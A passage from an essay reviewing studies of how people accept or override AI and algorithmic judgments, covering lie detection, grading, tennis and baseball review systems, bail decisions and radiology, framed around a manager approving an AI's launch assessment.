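The researchers compared several ways of prompting people to reconsider. One group looked again at each apartment separately. Another saw pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from how a model predicted most people would, but did not know why they were seeing those pairs. A third group saw pairs chosen the same way and were told that their ranking differed from the majority's.

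| How participants reconsidered | Share of displayed estimates they changed | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One apartment at a time | 29% | about $8,000 |
| Pairs ranked differently from the majority, no explanation | 69% | about $33,000 |
| The same kind of pairs, with an explanation | 74% | about $28,000 |
| One at a time, with a model's price estimate | 67% | about $105,000 |

Telling people that they disagreed with the majority made no significant difference to how often they changed an estimate or how much more accurate they became, beyond the effect of seeing the awkward pair.

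This was a gentle test because participants were not property experts and had just completed a tutorial that showed them how far off their guesses were. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues included the tutorial partly to prevent defensiveness, and they avoided presenting the message as negative feedback. An estate agent with 20 years' experience might have reacted differently. But the result suggests that contradiction causes little trouble among people who do not think of themselves as good at the task, as one would expect if self-image were the problem.

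### Adding praise to harsh criticism

Softening criticism should help if people reject it because of injured pride. Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, asked 137 people to write a cover letter for a job in social media marketing. A few days later, participants received a critique of 150–200 words and revised their letters. GPT-4 had written each critique, with instructions to be strict and harsh. Participants did not know the source, and only 26 guessed that it was ChatGPT.

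About half of the participants also saw a summary of about 50 words at the end of the critique that restated its points as opportunities. For example, the summary described the letter as "a promising foundation" after the critique had described it as excessively informal. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a score of either 4 or 2 out of 5.

People who saw the summary rated the critique fairer than those who saw the critique alone (6.17 versus 5.45 on a seven-point scale). They also thought better of whoever wrote it and felt more capable of making the revisions. But they didn't find the critique more useful or revise their letters more, and two raters who didn't know the study's purpose saw no difference in the quality of the revised letters.

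In comments afterwards, some participants linked their reaction to the tone. One had "completely ignored the rudest parts", and another had changed only a few things after feeling attacked. Yet the groups did not differ measurably. This may be partly because participants had little room to refuse changes, since everyone had to lengthen their letter from 250 words to at least 280. A reviewer who can reject a criticism outright might respond more to its tone.

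The random scores had the opposite effect to the summary. Participants who received 2 out of 5 felt worse than those who received 4, but they changed their letters more. The extra changes did not make the letters detectably better, which is perhaps unsurprising, since the scores had nothing to do with the letters' quality.

The summary did change what participants believed about their own revisions. Participants who saw it rated their effort and the quality of their revised letter at 5.62 out of 7, compared with 5.15 for the others, although the raters could not tell the two groups' letters apart. An employer who softened an AI's criticisms and then relied on staff to rate their own responses would probably conclude that the change had worked, even if the staff's work had not improved.

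## When accepting the assessment means judging someone else harshly

The "not ready" review criticises both the manager and the engineer who marked the migration script as checked. If the manager signs it, she might have to raise the mistake with the engineer. Even if her own work were faultless, she might refuse to sign because she wants to protect the engineer or avoid that conversation.

### Accusations of lying

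Calling someone a liar is an extreme case of harsh judgment. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to judge short written statements about experiences such as having surgery or causing a car accident. Some statements were truthful and some contained lies. Each came with a reason the writer might have lied, such as a larger insurance payout, and with an AI's verdict. The researchers made up the verdicts to control how often the AI was right. It was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for the others, and participants knew which accuracy rate applied to their AI.

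Participants and the AI both rated each statement on a slider from "lie" to "truth". On a 100-point version of this scale, participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to "truth" than the AI's when it called a statement a lie, and 5 points closer to "lie" when it called one true. The gap between their ratings and the AI's was largest when the AI was very confident. When it was very confident that a statement was a lie, the gap averaged 26 points with the accurate AI and 40 with the inaccurate one, compared with 15 and 23 when it was very confident that a statement was true.

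Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject accusations more when the AI is more confident, but a large departure from the AI's score is not necessarily a rejection. The table shows roughly where participants ended up, calculated by adding the average departure for each range of AI scores to that range's midpoint.

| AI's verdict | AI's score (0 = lie, 100 = truth) | Participants' average, AI right 89% of the time | Participants' average, AI right 54% of the time |
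|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, very confident | 0–10 | 31 | 45 |
| Lie, moderately confident | 21–30 | 40 | 47 |
| Lie, barely confident | 41–49 | 53 | 51 |
| Truth, barely confident | 51–59 | 63 | 61 |
| Truth, moderately confident | 70–79 | 71 | 64 |
| Truth, very confident | 90–100 | 80 | 72 |

With the accurate AI, participants ended at 53 after a barely confident accusation and at 31 after a very confident one, so confidence made accusations more persuasive. Participants departed further from the more confident AI only because its score moved by about 40 points while their ratings moved by about 21. Someone who ignored the AI and always answered 50 would have departed from it by about 5 points when it was barely confident and 45 when it was very confident. This reading also fits *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), which found that low-confidence advice led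 people to reject even accurate suggestions.

Some of the resistance was also correct. Loconte and colleagues assigned confidence at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a barely confident one. If the ratings are probabilities, the best rating after any accusation was 46 for the inaccurate AI and 11 for the accurate one. Participants averaged almost exactly 46 after the inaccurate AI's most confident accusations. With the accurate AI, they were about 20 points too trusting of the accused when the AI was very confident and 42 points too trusting when it was barely confident, though they could not have known that its confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

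Participants resisted accusations more than they resisted favourable verdicts. After the accurate AI's very confident verdicts of "truth", they were only about 9 points from the best answer. Their resistance also made their judgements less accurate than the AI's. Given a random truthful statement and a random lie, the accurate AI would give the truthful one the higher score 90% of the time, while participants who saw its verdicts would do so 76% of the time. Participants with the inaccurate AI did not do statistically significantly better than it did. Loconte and colleagues cite a similar study from 2021, in which an algorithm detected lies with 69% accuracy and human corrections reduced that accuracy to chance.

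### Why participants resisted

Loconte and colleagues offer truth-default theory as one explanation. It holds that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. The theory fits the extra trust after accusations but not the extra suspicion after confident verdicts of "truth". A preference for moderate answers, combined with a lean of 5 to 9 points towards honesty, would produce both effects.

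Another explanation is that people overestimate their ability to spot lies. Participants who thought they were better at it than the AI deviated more from its verdicts (a correlation of 0.34). Even those with the accurate AI rated themselves slightly above it on average, although untrained people do only about as well as chance at detecting lies. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so they may have been justifying what they had done. And people who think they are better than the AI have a reason to discount all of its verdicts, not accusations in particular.

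The explanation most relevant to the manager is that falsely accusing someone has bad social consequences. The experiment could not test this, because nothing happened to writers whom participants called liars, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. Setionago (2026) also points out in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* that participants only read written statements, without the conversation in which people normally judge whether someone is lying. The manager, by contrast, could ask the engineer what happened.

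People may underreact to a confident AI even when they aren't accusing anyone. In an interview published by MIT IDE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's research group on the digital economy, a researcher describes giving fact-checkers an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone.

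### Accusations that cost the accused money

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, gave accusations a real cost. They had 2,040 people each read one statement about somebody's weekend plans and decide whether it was true. These "judges" earned £0.50 for a correct answer. They knew that half of the statements in the pool were lies, and that the writer would lose pay if they made an accusation, whether or not it was justified. The study therefore has a known answer, real authority and a stake, although the stake is mostly someone else's.

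Without an AI, judges called only 19% of statements lies. Another group saw the verdict of an algorithm that was right 67% of the time. They agreed with 87% of its "true" verdicts but only 40% of its "lie" verdicts. Its "lie" verdicts were right 63% of the time, so a judge with no better evidence lost about 13p on average by rejecting one.

Results from a third group suggest that most of these judges ignored the AI altogether, rather than resisting its accusations in particular. Judges in the third group could buy the algorithm's verdict for £0.05, and 31% did. The buyers followed 85% of its accusations. The others, who never saw a verdict, called about 20% of statements lies, much like the judges who had no AI. If 31% of the group who saw the verdict automatically had behaved like buyers and the rest had ignored the AI, 40% of judges would have made an accusation after a "lie" verdict and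 about 15% after a "true" one. The actual figures were 40% and 13%.

Many judges who seemed to accept the "true" verdicts may therefore have been going to say "true" anyway. Judges who asked for the verdict were not clearly more willing to accuse people, either. Those who asked but didn't receive it called 28% of statements lies, compared with 21% for those who hadn't asked, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most judges seem to have been reluctant to accuse anyone, rather than reluctant to believe an AI's accusation.

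It is less clear whether concern for the writer caused that reluctance. The guilt judges expected to feel about a false accusation did not predict whether they asked for the verdict, but it could still have affected whether they acted on it. People also seem to accept accusations more readily when they have to accuse someone and are only deciding whom. In an experiment in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to say which of several people was a terrorist. Nobody chose person C without help, but 35% did after learning that an AI had.

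### Harsh marks from an AI

Teachers can be less likely to correct a harsh judgement of a student when it is labelled as an AI's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. About half read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI had. The teachers also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. Some saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8, while others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2.

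The mark was always wrong, so a teacher who left it unchanged wrongly approved it. Participants given Loconte and colleagues' accurate AI mostly had the chance to make the opposite error, a wrongful rejection. The table shows how far, on average, teachers' final marks were from the fair mark.

| | Mark labelled as a colleague's | Mark labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 was too low (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
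| 5 was too high (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the low mark less when they thought an AI had given it. The difference in the table is about 14%, and it rises to 22% after Goulas and colleagues adjust for teachers' subject, location, experience and other characteristics. The AI label made no significant difference to how much teachers corrected the high mark. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on the low mark, but the two effects differed significantly from each other. Simple automation bias would have made teachers defer to the AI in both cases.

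The teachers also resembled the reluctant judges in that, under both labels, they removed more of the error when the correction helped the student. The AI label reduced this generosity from about 0.55 points to 0.23. This comparison is rough because the student's answers differed between the two versions.

Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people read an AI's strictness as competence. Goulas and colleagues cite a similar result from Teresa Amabile's 1983 study, *Brilliant but Cruel*, in which readers thought negative book reviewers were more intelligent than positive ones.

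Goulas and colleagues' own evidence is harder to interpret. Teachers rated the original grader's ability after giving their own marks, and these ratings statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on the low mark. Yet teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, whether the mark was too low or too high. The gap was smaller for the low mark, which fits the idea that strictness improved the AI's reputation, but this does not explain why teachers would defer more to a grader they considered less able. Because the ratings came after the marks, teachers may also have chosen them partly to justify their marks.

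The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. Teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, so the effect does not seem to reflect general enthusiasm for AI marking. No real student received these marks, and the teachers had nothing to lose by changing them.

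### Verdicts people hesitate to give

The marks and lies in these experiments had correct answers, but many judgements of other people do not. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) asked people about refusing to help someone with a reputation for not helping others. Most would not call the refusal good or bad. Researchers have since used such cases to study whether people accept an AI's verdict when they have no firm view of their own. These people are less likely to accept a verdict because they already agree with it than Liu and Moore's participants, whose politics affected whether they would act on an AI's finding.

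*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two of these experiments. In the first, participants read about an employee who refused to help a selfish colleague, and then saw a manager's verdict that this was good or bad. They were somewhat less accepting of the negative verdict, but their acceptance did not differ significantly between human and AI managers. Yamamoto and Suzuki (2023), in *Differences in acceptance of AI and human judgment in indirect reciprocity*, also report no significant difference, possibly from the same experiment. They also found that people who worried more about AI rated its negative verdicts lower, and its positive ones higher, than people who worried less.

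In the second experiment, participants saw two conflicting verdicts side by side. They preferred the AI's verdict to the human's only when the AI called the refusal good and the human called it bad. When the verdicts were reversed, they had no clear preference, so a preference for lenient verdicts does not explain the result. The researchers suggest that a human who approves of the refusal may seem to be endorsing revenge, while an AI may seem to be applying a rule, but they did not measure what participants thought about either evaluator's motives. The preference appeared in only one of several conditions, so the result needs to be replicated.

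*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two experiments with a harsher choice. In each, more than 1,700 people in Japan acted as jurors sentencing someone who had killed a relative. A judge and an AI always disagreed, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants were more lenient when there were mitigating circumstances, such as domestic violence by the victim, but whether the judge or the AI recommended prison made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 948 of 1,735 participants for failing questions about the case, so the result describes unusually attentive jurors.

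### What could reconcile these findings

The lie-detection and marking experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Loconte et al. and von Schenk et al. compared harsh and lenient verdicts from the same AI and found that people leaned towards leniency. Goulas et al. compared a harsh verdict from an AI with the same verdict from a human and found that people corrected the AI's less. Someone could be reluctant to judge others harshly and still be more willing to do so when the harsh verdict comes from an AI than when it comes from a human.

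People leaned towards leniency in more of the experiments, including the first one on moral verdicts. The effect of the AI label is less consistent. It favoured harshness among the teachers and leniency in one condition of the second moral experiment, and it made no detectable difference to the jurors. If people generally read an AI's strictness as competence, its recommendation of prison should have carried more weight with the jurors than the judge's did.

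Marking a student's work may also differ from accusing someone of lying. A mark of 5 implies nothing about a student's honesty, and a teacher could be harsh by leaving an existing mark in place, whereas Loconte and colleagues' participants had to move a slider from its midpoint to call someone a liar. None of these experiments compared marking with accusing, or varied which verdict would stand if the reviewer did nothing.

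A reviewer may also find a harsh verdict easier to accept if the AI seems responsible for it. Goulas and colleagues estimated that how responsible teachers considered the grader accounted for about 47% of the label's effect on the low mark, though this estimate overlaps with the one for ability. Hüholt (2026) found that people were more willing to delegate a moral decision to an AI than to another person. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people who bought the algorithm's verdict may have been passing on accountability for their accusations, but the buyers were mainly people who thought the algorithm was better than humans at spotting lies. None of these studies varied who would have to answer for the verdict.

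If blame does matter, an approval step could make reviewers more reluctant to accept a harsh verdict, because their names would be on it. The engineer would hear about the faulty script from the manager, in a report she had signed. The manager might sign more readily if the AI sent its finding to the engineer directly, but she might then also sign when the finding was wrong.

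## When a machine can publicly correct the decision

The AI's verdict has no effect unless the manager signs. In some professional sports, the machine's verdict overrides the person's. A tennis or baseball official makes a call, a player who disagrees can ask for a machine to check it, and the call changes if the machine's measurement contradicts it, whether or not the official agrees. Studies of these officials therefore can't show how often people mistakenly reject a machine's output, but they do show how people behave once they have lost the power to reject it.

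Sport is also unusually easy to study. Cameras record where every ball went, so researchers know which calls were wrong, including those that nobody challenged. Officials also have a stake, because they are corrected in front of the players and the crowd. Sport lacks only one of the three elements of a decisive study, because officials have no authority to reject the machine's correction.

### Close calls in tennis

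Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to work out where a tennis ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm. From March 2006, players at major tournaments could use it to challenge a limited number of line calls. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' original calls with and without this review. They could do so because Hawk-Eye was recording matches at some tournaments before players could challenge calls.

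Their data cover 698 men's singles matches, 109 played without review and 589 with it. The records gave the position of each ball but not the call, so the researchers inferred the call from what happened next. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, for example, they concluded that the officials had called it in.

Officials became more willing to call close balls in. For balls landing within 20 mm of the line, on either side, the share they called in rose from 42.8% to 49.0%. As a result, the error rate on balls that were just out rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. The rate of mistaken "out" calls on balls that were just in fell by 4.1 points.

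The 4.1-point fall is not statistically significant by itself, and the 8.6-point rise is borderline (p = 0.052). The evidence that the two moved in opposite directions is stronger. Almog and colleagues compared the change just outside the line with the average change in the first 40 mm inside it and found a gap of 14.5 points (p = 0.034).

Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and almost all the tournaments without it came earlier, so something else may have changed. A leading tennis official told the researchers that umpires' training had stayed the same and that they had not been told to call more balls in. Among tournaments that appear in the data both with and without review, the gap was still 10.2 points, but this sample is too small to rule out chance (p = 0.152).

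### Why an "out" call is harder to put right

When review reverses a mistaken "in" call, the remedy is usually simple. The challenger wins the point, or the server takes a second serve if the ball was a first serve. But a mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, and the players can't resume the rally where it left off. The chair umpire has to judge whether the call interfered with play and then either award the point or order a replay, and one of the players is likely to object.

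An official who is unsure about a ball can avoid that argument by calling it in. A wish to avoid being overruled would not explain the choice as easily, because in matches with review, players got 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls within 100 mm of the line reversed, compared with 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. On those averages, an official who only wanted fewer reversals should have called more balls out.

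Officials may also have been learning. Before review, they made about three mistaken "out" calls for every two mistaken "in" calls, and afterwards the numbers were almost equal. An official who saw on the big screen that he had been calling too many balls out would correct himself even if he didn't care about arguments or embarrassment. But correcting a bias should reduce mistakes overall, and the mistake rate on the closest serves rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%. Learning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

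The researchers have become more cautious about what caused the shift. An earlier version of their paper attributed it to the psychological burden of being overruled, according to *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of baseball umpires. Kellogg Insight's article about that version, *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024), mentioned shame and embarrassment alongside the awkward remedy. In the 2026 version of their paper, the researchers put more weight on the different consequences of the two mistakes, and say that their data cannot separate embarrassment from learning, concern for reputation or a wish to avoid disputes. In the laboratory experiment described earlier, people followed an AI less when someone would review how much they relied on it. That makes embarrassment a plausible cause, but doesn't show that it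 influenced these officials.

Officials' later calls in the same match give a little more evidence. After a reversal, officials tended to avoid the mistake that the machine had just corrected. Some of this would happen by chance, since an official who has just made one kind of mistake will often make fewer of them afterwards. Almog and colleagues therefore compared calls made after reversals with calls made after failed challenges. Officials were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a close ball in after a reversed "out" call than after an "out" call that review had upheld. After a reversed "in" call, they shifted towards "out" by 6.7 points, which was not quite statistically significant. The shift was larger after wrong "out" calls, the more troublesome mistake, but the difference between the two shifts could easily be due to chance, and players had chosen which calls to challenge.

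### Whether officials became careless

Almog and colleagues found no evidence that officials stop trying to avoid mistakes when they know a machine will catch them. On calls within 100 mm of the line, officials' mistake rate fell by 1.1 percentage points from 13.6%, with a standard error of 0.8, so the true change may have been zero. The 2024 article reported a fall of about the same size, 8% of the original rate, as an improvement in accuracy.

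The average combines serves and other shots. The mistake rate fell by 2.3 points on other shots, which average 83 km/h, but did not change overall on serves, which travel at about 150 km/h. Officials may have had more room to improve on the slower balls by paying attention, though nobody measured their attention.

Players challenged so few calls that about two-thirds of mistaken "in" calls and nearly four-fifths of mistaken "out" calls stood. Officials therefore could not rely on Hawk-Eye to correct every mistake. A system that checked every call might encourage more carelessness.

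### What review is worth once people respond

An organisation deciding whether to buy a review system might count its staff's current mistakes, estimate how many the system would catch and compare the benefit with the price. Almog and colleagues call this the engineering benchmark. It assumes that staff will go on making the same mistakes. Their alternative uses the mistakes that officials actually made under review:

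saving = losses without review − losses from mistakes still standing − cost of remedying corrected mistakes

They calculate the saving separately for mistaken "in" and "out" calls, then add the two. Review is worth buying if the total exceeds its price. The table shows how many mistakes would remain for every 100 calls within 100 mm of the line.

| Mistakes left standing per 100 calls | No review | Review, if officials had not changed | Review, with officials' actual calls |
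|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls | 5.6 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Mistaken "out" calls | 8.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 10.2 | 9.0 |

If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and corrections cost nothing to carry out, review removes about 3.7 mistakes per 100 close calls under the engineering benchmark, and about 4.9 based on the actual calls. The second figure would justify spending 32% more on review. Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court per week in 2007, and the researchers assume 625 close calls in that time. At that price, review would pay for itself if each uncorrected mistake cost at least $1,645, compared with $2,174 under the benchmark.

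The benchmark switches from understating the value of review to overstating it once a mistaken "in" call costs more than about four times as much as a mistaken "out" call. This is because officials left about 0.4 more mistaken "in" calls standing than the benchmark assumes, and 1.6 fewer mistaken "out" calls. For example, if a mistaken "out" call costs $400 and a mistaken "in" call costs $4,000, an organisation using the benchmark would buy the system at $50,000 a week, but one that allowed for its staff's response would not.

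Remedies can also cost so much that correcting a mistake saves nothing, in which case review has no value under the engineering benchmark. Review could still be worthwhile if the prospect of it made people more accurate, but each uncorrected mistake would have to cost about $5,650 for that improvement to cover Hawk-Eye's price.

The evidence for the 32% is weaker than the evidence for a possible reversal. The 32% comes almost entirely from a fall in officials' total mistakes, from 13.9 to 12.5 per 100 calls before any correction. Those figures are not adjusted for differences between tournaments, and with that adjustment the fall is the uncertain 1.1 points described above. The possible reversal depends only on people swapping one kind of mistake for another, and the evidence for that is better. Either way, estimating a review system's value requires separate figures for each kind of mistake,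 as does the calculation for an approval step in a later section.

### Balls and strikes in baseball

In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through an imaginary area called the strike zone and a ball if it did not. Major League Baseball began letting players challenge these calls in 2026. Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A camera system decides each challenge, and everyone in the ballpark can see the result.

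Lee and colleagues examined 8,447 challenges from the start of the season to 24 August, of which 53.6% overturned the umpire's call. The proportion was about the same over the full regular season, when players won 5,686 of 10,557 challenges, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Umpires' error rate across all calls is lower, since players mostly challenge calls that they think are mistaken. The machine publicly corrected an umpire more than twice in an average game.

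After the machine changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called more strikes near the same edge of the zone for the rest of the game than umpires whose calls the machine had upheld. After it changed a strike to a ball, umpires seemed to call fewer strikes there, but that effect was not statistically significant. Calls at the other edges did not detectably change. Neither adjustment was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, before any new correction, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small one. As in tennis, players chose which calls to challenge, so overturned and upheld calls may have differed in other ways.

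Lee and colleagues also compared the 2026 season with the previous 11, using more than four million pitches. Umpires called a smaller strike zone in 2026 than the earlier trend predicted. The share of pitches outside the zone that they called strikes fell by a third to a half, depending on the type of pitch. They did not make correspondingly fewer mistakes on pitches inside the zone, and for changeups those mistakes increased. Here too, the mix of mistakes changed more clearly than the umpires' ability to tell balls from strikes.

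Dave Roberts, manager of the Los Angeles Dodgers, instead says in CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* that umpires are concentrating harder because nobody wants to be embarrassed. If so, the boundary between called balls and called strikes should be sharper than the existing trend predicted. In 2026 it was about as sharp as predicted.

The smaller zone may have little to do with embarrassment, because the league changed the official strike zone when it introduced challenges. The new zone is a flat rectangle whose top and bottom depend only on the batter's height. Fox News' *MLB's new automated strike zone has created a massive unintended consequence* (2026) reports that it is smaller at the top and sides than the zone umpires used in 2025. Umpires who followed the new definition would have called fewer strikes even if nobody could challenge them. Lee and colleagues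 measured every season against the same fixed zone and adjusted for the official definitions, but both changes applied to every umpire from the same day, so there is no comparison group to separate their effects.

Umpires' favouritism towards star batters and pitchers also shrank in 2026, most clearly for batters. Before then, umpires tended to call a smaller strike zone for batters who had often been chosen as All-Stars, which helped them, and a larger one for All-Star pitchers. In 2026 umpires still called a larger zone when the batter was one ball from a free walk to first base than when he was one strike from being out. It is not obvious why the new definition would reduce favouritism towards stars but leave that habit in place, so the prospect of public correction may have played some part.

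*Avoiding Being Caught*, another 2026 baseball study, provides more direct evidence of anticipation. Almog and colleagues cite it as showing that umpires can shift their calls within a game when the pressure from possible challenges is uneven.

### The response moves to an earlier decision

A single correction seems to affect officials only briefly, at least in baseball, but the constant possibility of correction may affect them for longer. In tennis, officials' readiness to call close balls in was falling slightly each month before review began, and rose by about 0.6 points a month afterwards. They could do nothing about a reversal once the screen had shown it, but they could still choose which mistake to risk when they made the call.

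The manager could do something similar. Suppose her employer let the AI block any launch and announced every block to the whole company. She could no longer refuse to sign. But if the AI examined only projects she had declared ready, she could avoid embarrassment by waiting longer to declare them ready. Some of the extra time might go on useful tests, and some would delay projects that were already fit to launch. Nobody would count those delays as mistakes, because the AI would never have assessed the projects when they could have launched.

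Tennis is unusual in that researchers can measure both kinds of mistake. Almog gives Kellogg Insight the example of a judge who releases fewer defendants because an algorithm might overrule a release. If the judge wrongly keeps someone in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned for trial. Fewer corrections could then look like better judgement when people had only switched to mistakes the system could not detect.

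How far these results extend to approval steps depends partly on how accurate the machine is. Hawk-Eye is close to perfect at judging line calls, so officials had little reason to dispute it. Tournaments were more reluctant to rely on it where people had other evidence. Clay-court tournaments, where the ball leaves a visible mark, did not use Hawk-Eye review in those years, and one experienced official explained that it might disagree with the mark the umpire was pointing at. An AI that assesses software projects is wrong more often than Hawk-Eye, and the manager will usually have evidence of her own. She might respond to a block by arguing about whether the AI was right, which the tennis officials had little chance to do.

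The officials may also have been responding to being reviewed at all. No one in tennis tested a panel of human referees with the same power to reverse a call on a big screen, so the comparison cannot show whether it mattered that a machine made the correction.

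## What overrides by judges, recruiters and doctors show

Judges, recruiters and doctors can usually refuse an algorithm's recommendation, unlike the tennis and baseball officials. Several large studies have measured the effect of these overrides, which often make decisions worse on average. It is harder to tell how much of this harm occurs because the recommendation was unwelcome, and how much because the professional misjudged the case.

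### Results that nobody sees

Outside sport, people can usually see the result of only the option they chose. If the manager delays her launch, nobody finds out whether the project would have failed.

This can distort any check of the AI's accuracy. Suppose her employer counts failures among the projects that the AI rated "not ready" but managers launched anyway. If managers can tell which flagged projects are safer, they will have launched those. The launched projects will then fail less often than flagged projects in general would, so the AI will look less accurate than it is.

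Professionals may also have private information that justifies an override, or they may disagree with a recommendation without disputing the prediction behind it. A strict judge and a lenient one can agree that a defendant has a 20% chance of reoffending and still make different decisions.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The firms adopted the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. An earlier draft reported that workers hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer.

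Managers could still overrule the test. Nobody knows how long the applicants they rejected would have stayed, so the researchers compared managers who were choosing from similar pools of applicants. Workers hired by the managers who overruled the test most left sooner, which suggests that overruling it did not usually draw on useful knowledge.

The earlier draft concluded that managers made exceptions because they were biased, not because they were better informed. In the more cautious final version, Hoffman and colleagues write that managers often overrule the test because they are "biased or mistaken", and not only because they know more. This allows for some good overrides. A bad override could come from bias, as when a manager hires someone she would enjoy working with, or from a mistake, such as putting too much faith in a good interview. Data on job tenure cannot show which of the two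 was the cause.

### Bail judges

Bail judges in the United States decide whether an arrested person waits for trial in jail or at liberty. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. By law, the judges could consider only that risk. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

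To separate poor prediction from strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

loss from discretion = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

The second term includes people whom the judge detained, so nobody could observe it directly. But the court assigned cases almost at random among the judges on duty, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show how nearly all such defendants behave when free. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that score were released, then repeated this for other scores. Without the random assignment, the same records would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing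 worse than the algorithm.

With it, they estimate that 90% of judges did worse. Discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though with a standard error of 14 points. The 2025 journal version by Angelova and colleagues reports the same 90% figure.

The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides, and many individual overrides must have been right. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, those figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct. The margin of error is wide enough that the true rate could have been as high as among those released. Even so, the judges were evidently not very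 good at picking out the dangerous defendants.

A bail judge has a reason to find a recommendation of release unwelcome, because the judge may be blamed if the defendant commits a violent crime, whereas nobody notices a harmless person in jail. But fear of blame probably doesn't explain most overrides, since nearly half of them were releases. In every 100 cases, the judges detained about ten people whom the algorithm would have released, and released almost nine whom it would have detained.

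The method also excludes the effect of fear on how strict judges are. A judge who feared headlines might detain the riskiest 30% of defendants instead of the riskiest 15%, but her loss on this measure would be zero as long as she ranked them as the algorithm did. The 2.4 points therefore come from judges ranking defendants differently from the algorithm, not from being stricter.

Fear could also affect the ranking if judges were especially reluctant to release people whose crimes would make the news. Angelova and colleagues partly tested this by counting only arrests for violent offences, and by weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. With the weighting, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A judge trying to prevent the most harmful crimes should have done better on that test, although social cost is not the same as bad publicity.

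The best 10% of judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for similar-looking defendants. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warning signs court officers had noted. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. Years of experience did not predict which group a judge belonged to.

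The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. They may have misread the probabilities, since one vivid case is almost no evidence about the next defendant. They may equally have feared being the next judge to release someone who is then arrested for such an offence.

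### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Blame and publicity matter less in an experiment that uses old X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess patients from a set of 324 past cases, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease and sometimes without. Some radiologists read the same patients both ways, at least two weeks apart. Many of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

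The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. Confident predictions that a disease was absent improved their accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it. Agarwal and colleagues had put this more mildly in 2023, writing that AI predictions did not help uniformly.

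The researchers fitted a formula to how radiologists combined the two opinions:

log odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

A perfect reasoner would give both a weight of 1, but count the AI's evidence only to the extent that it added something new. The AI's evidence overlapped with the radiologist's because both came from the same X-ray, but radiologists behaved as though there were no overlap.

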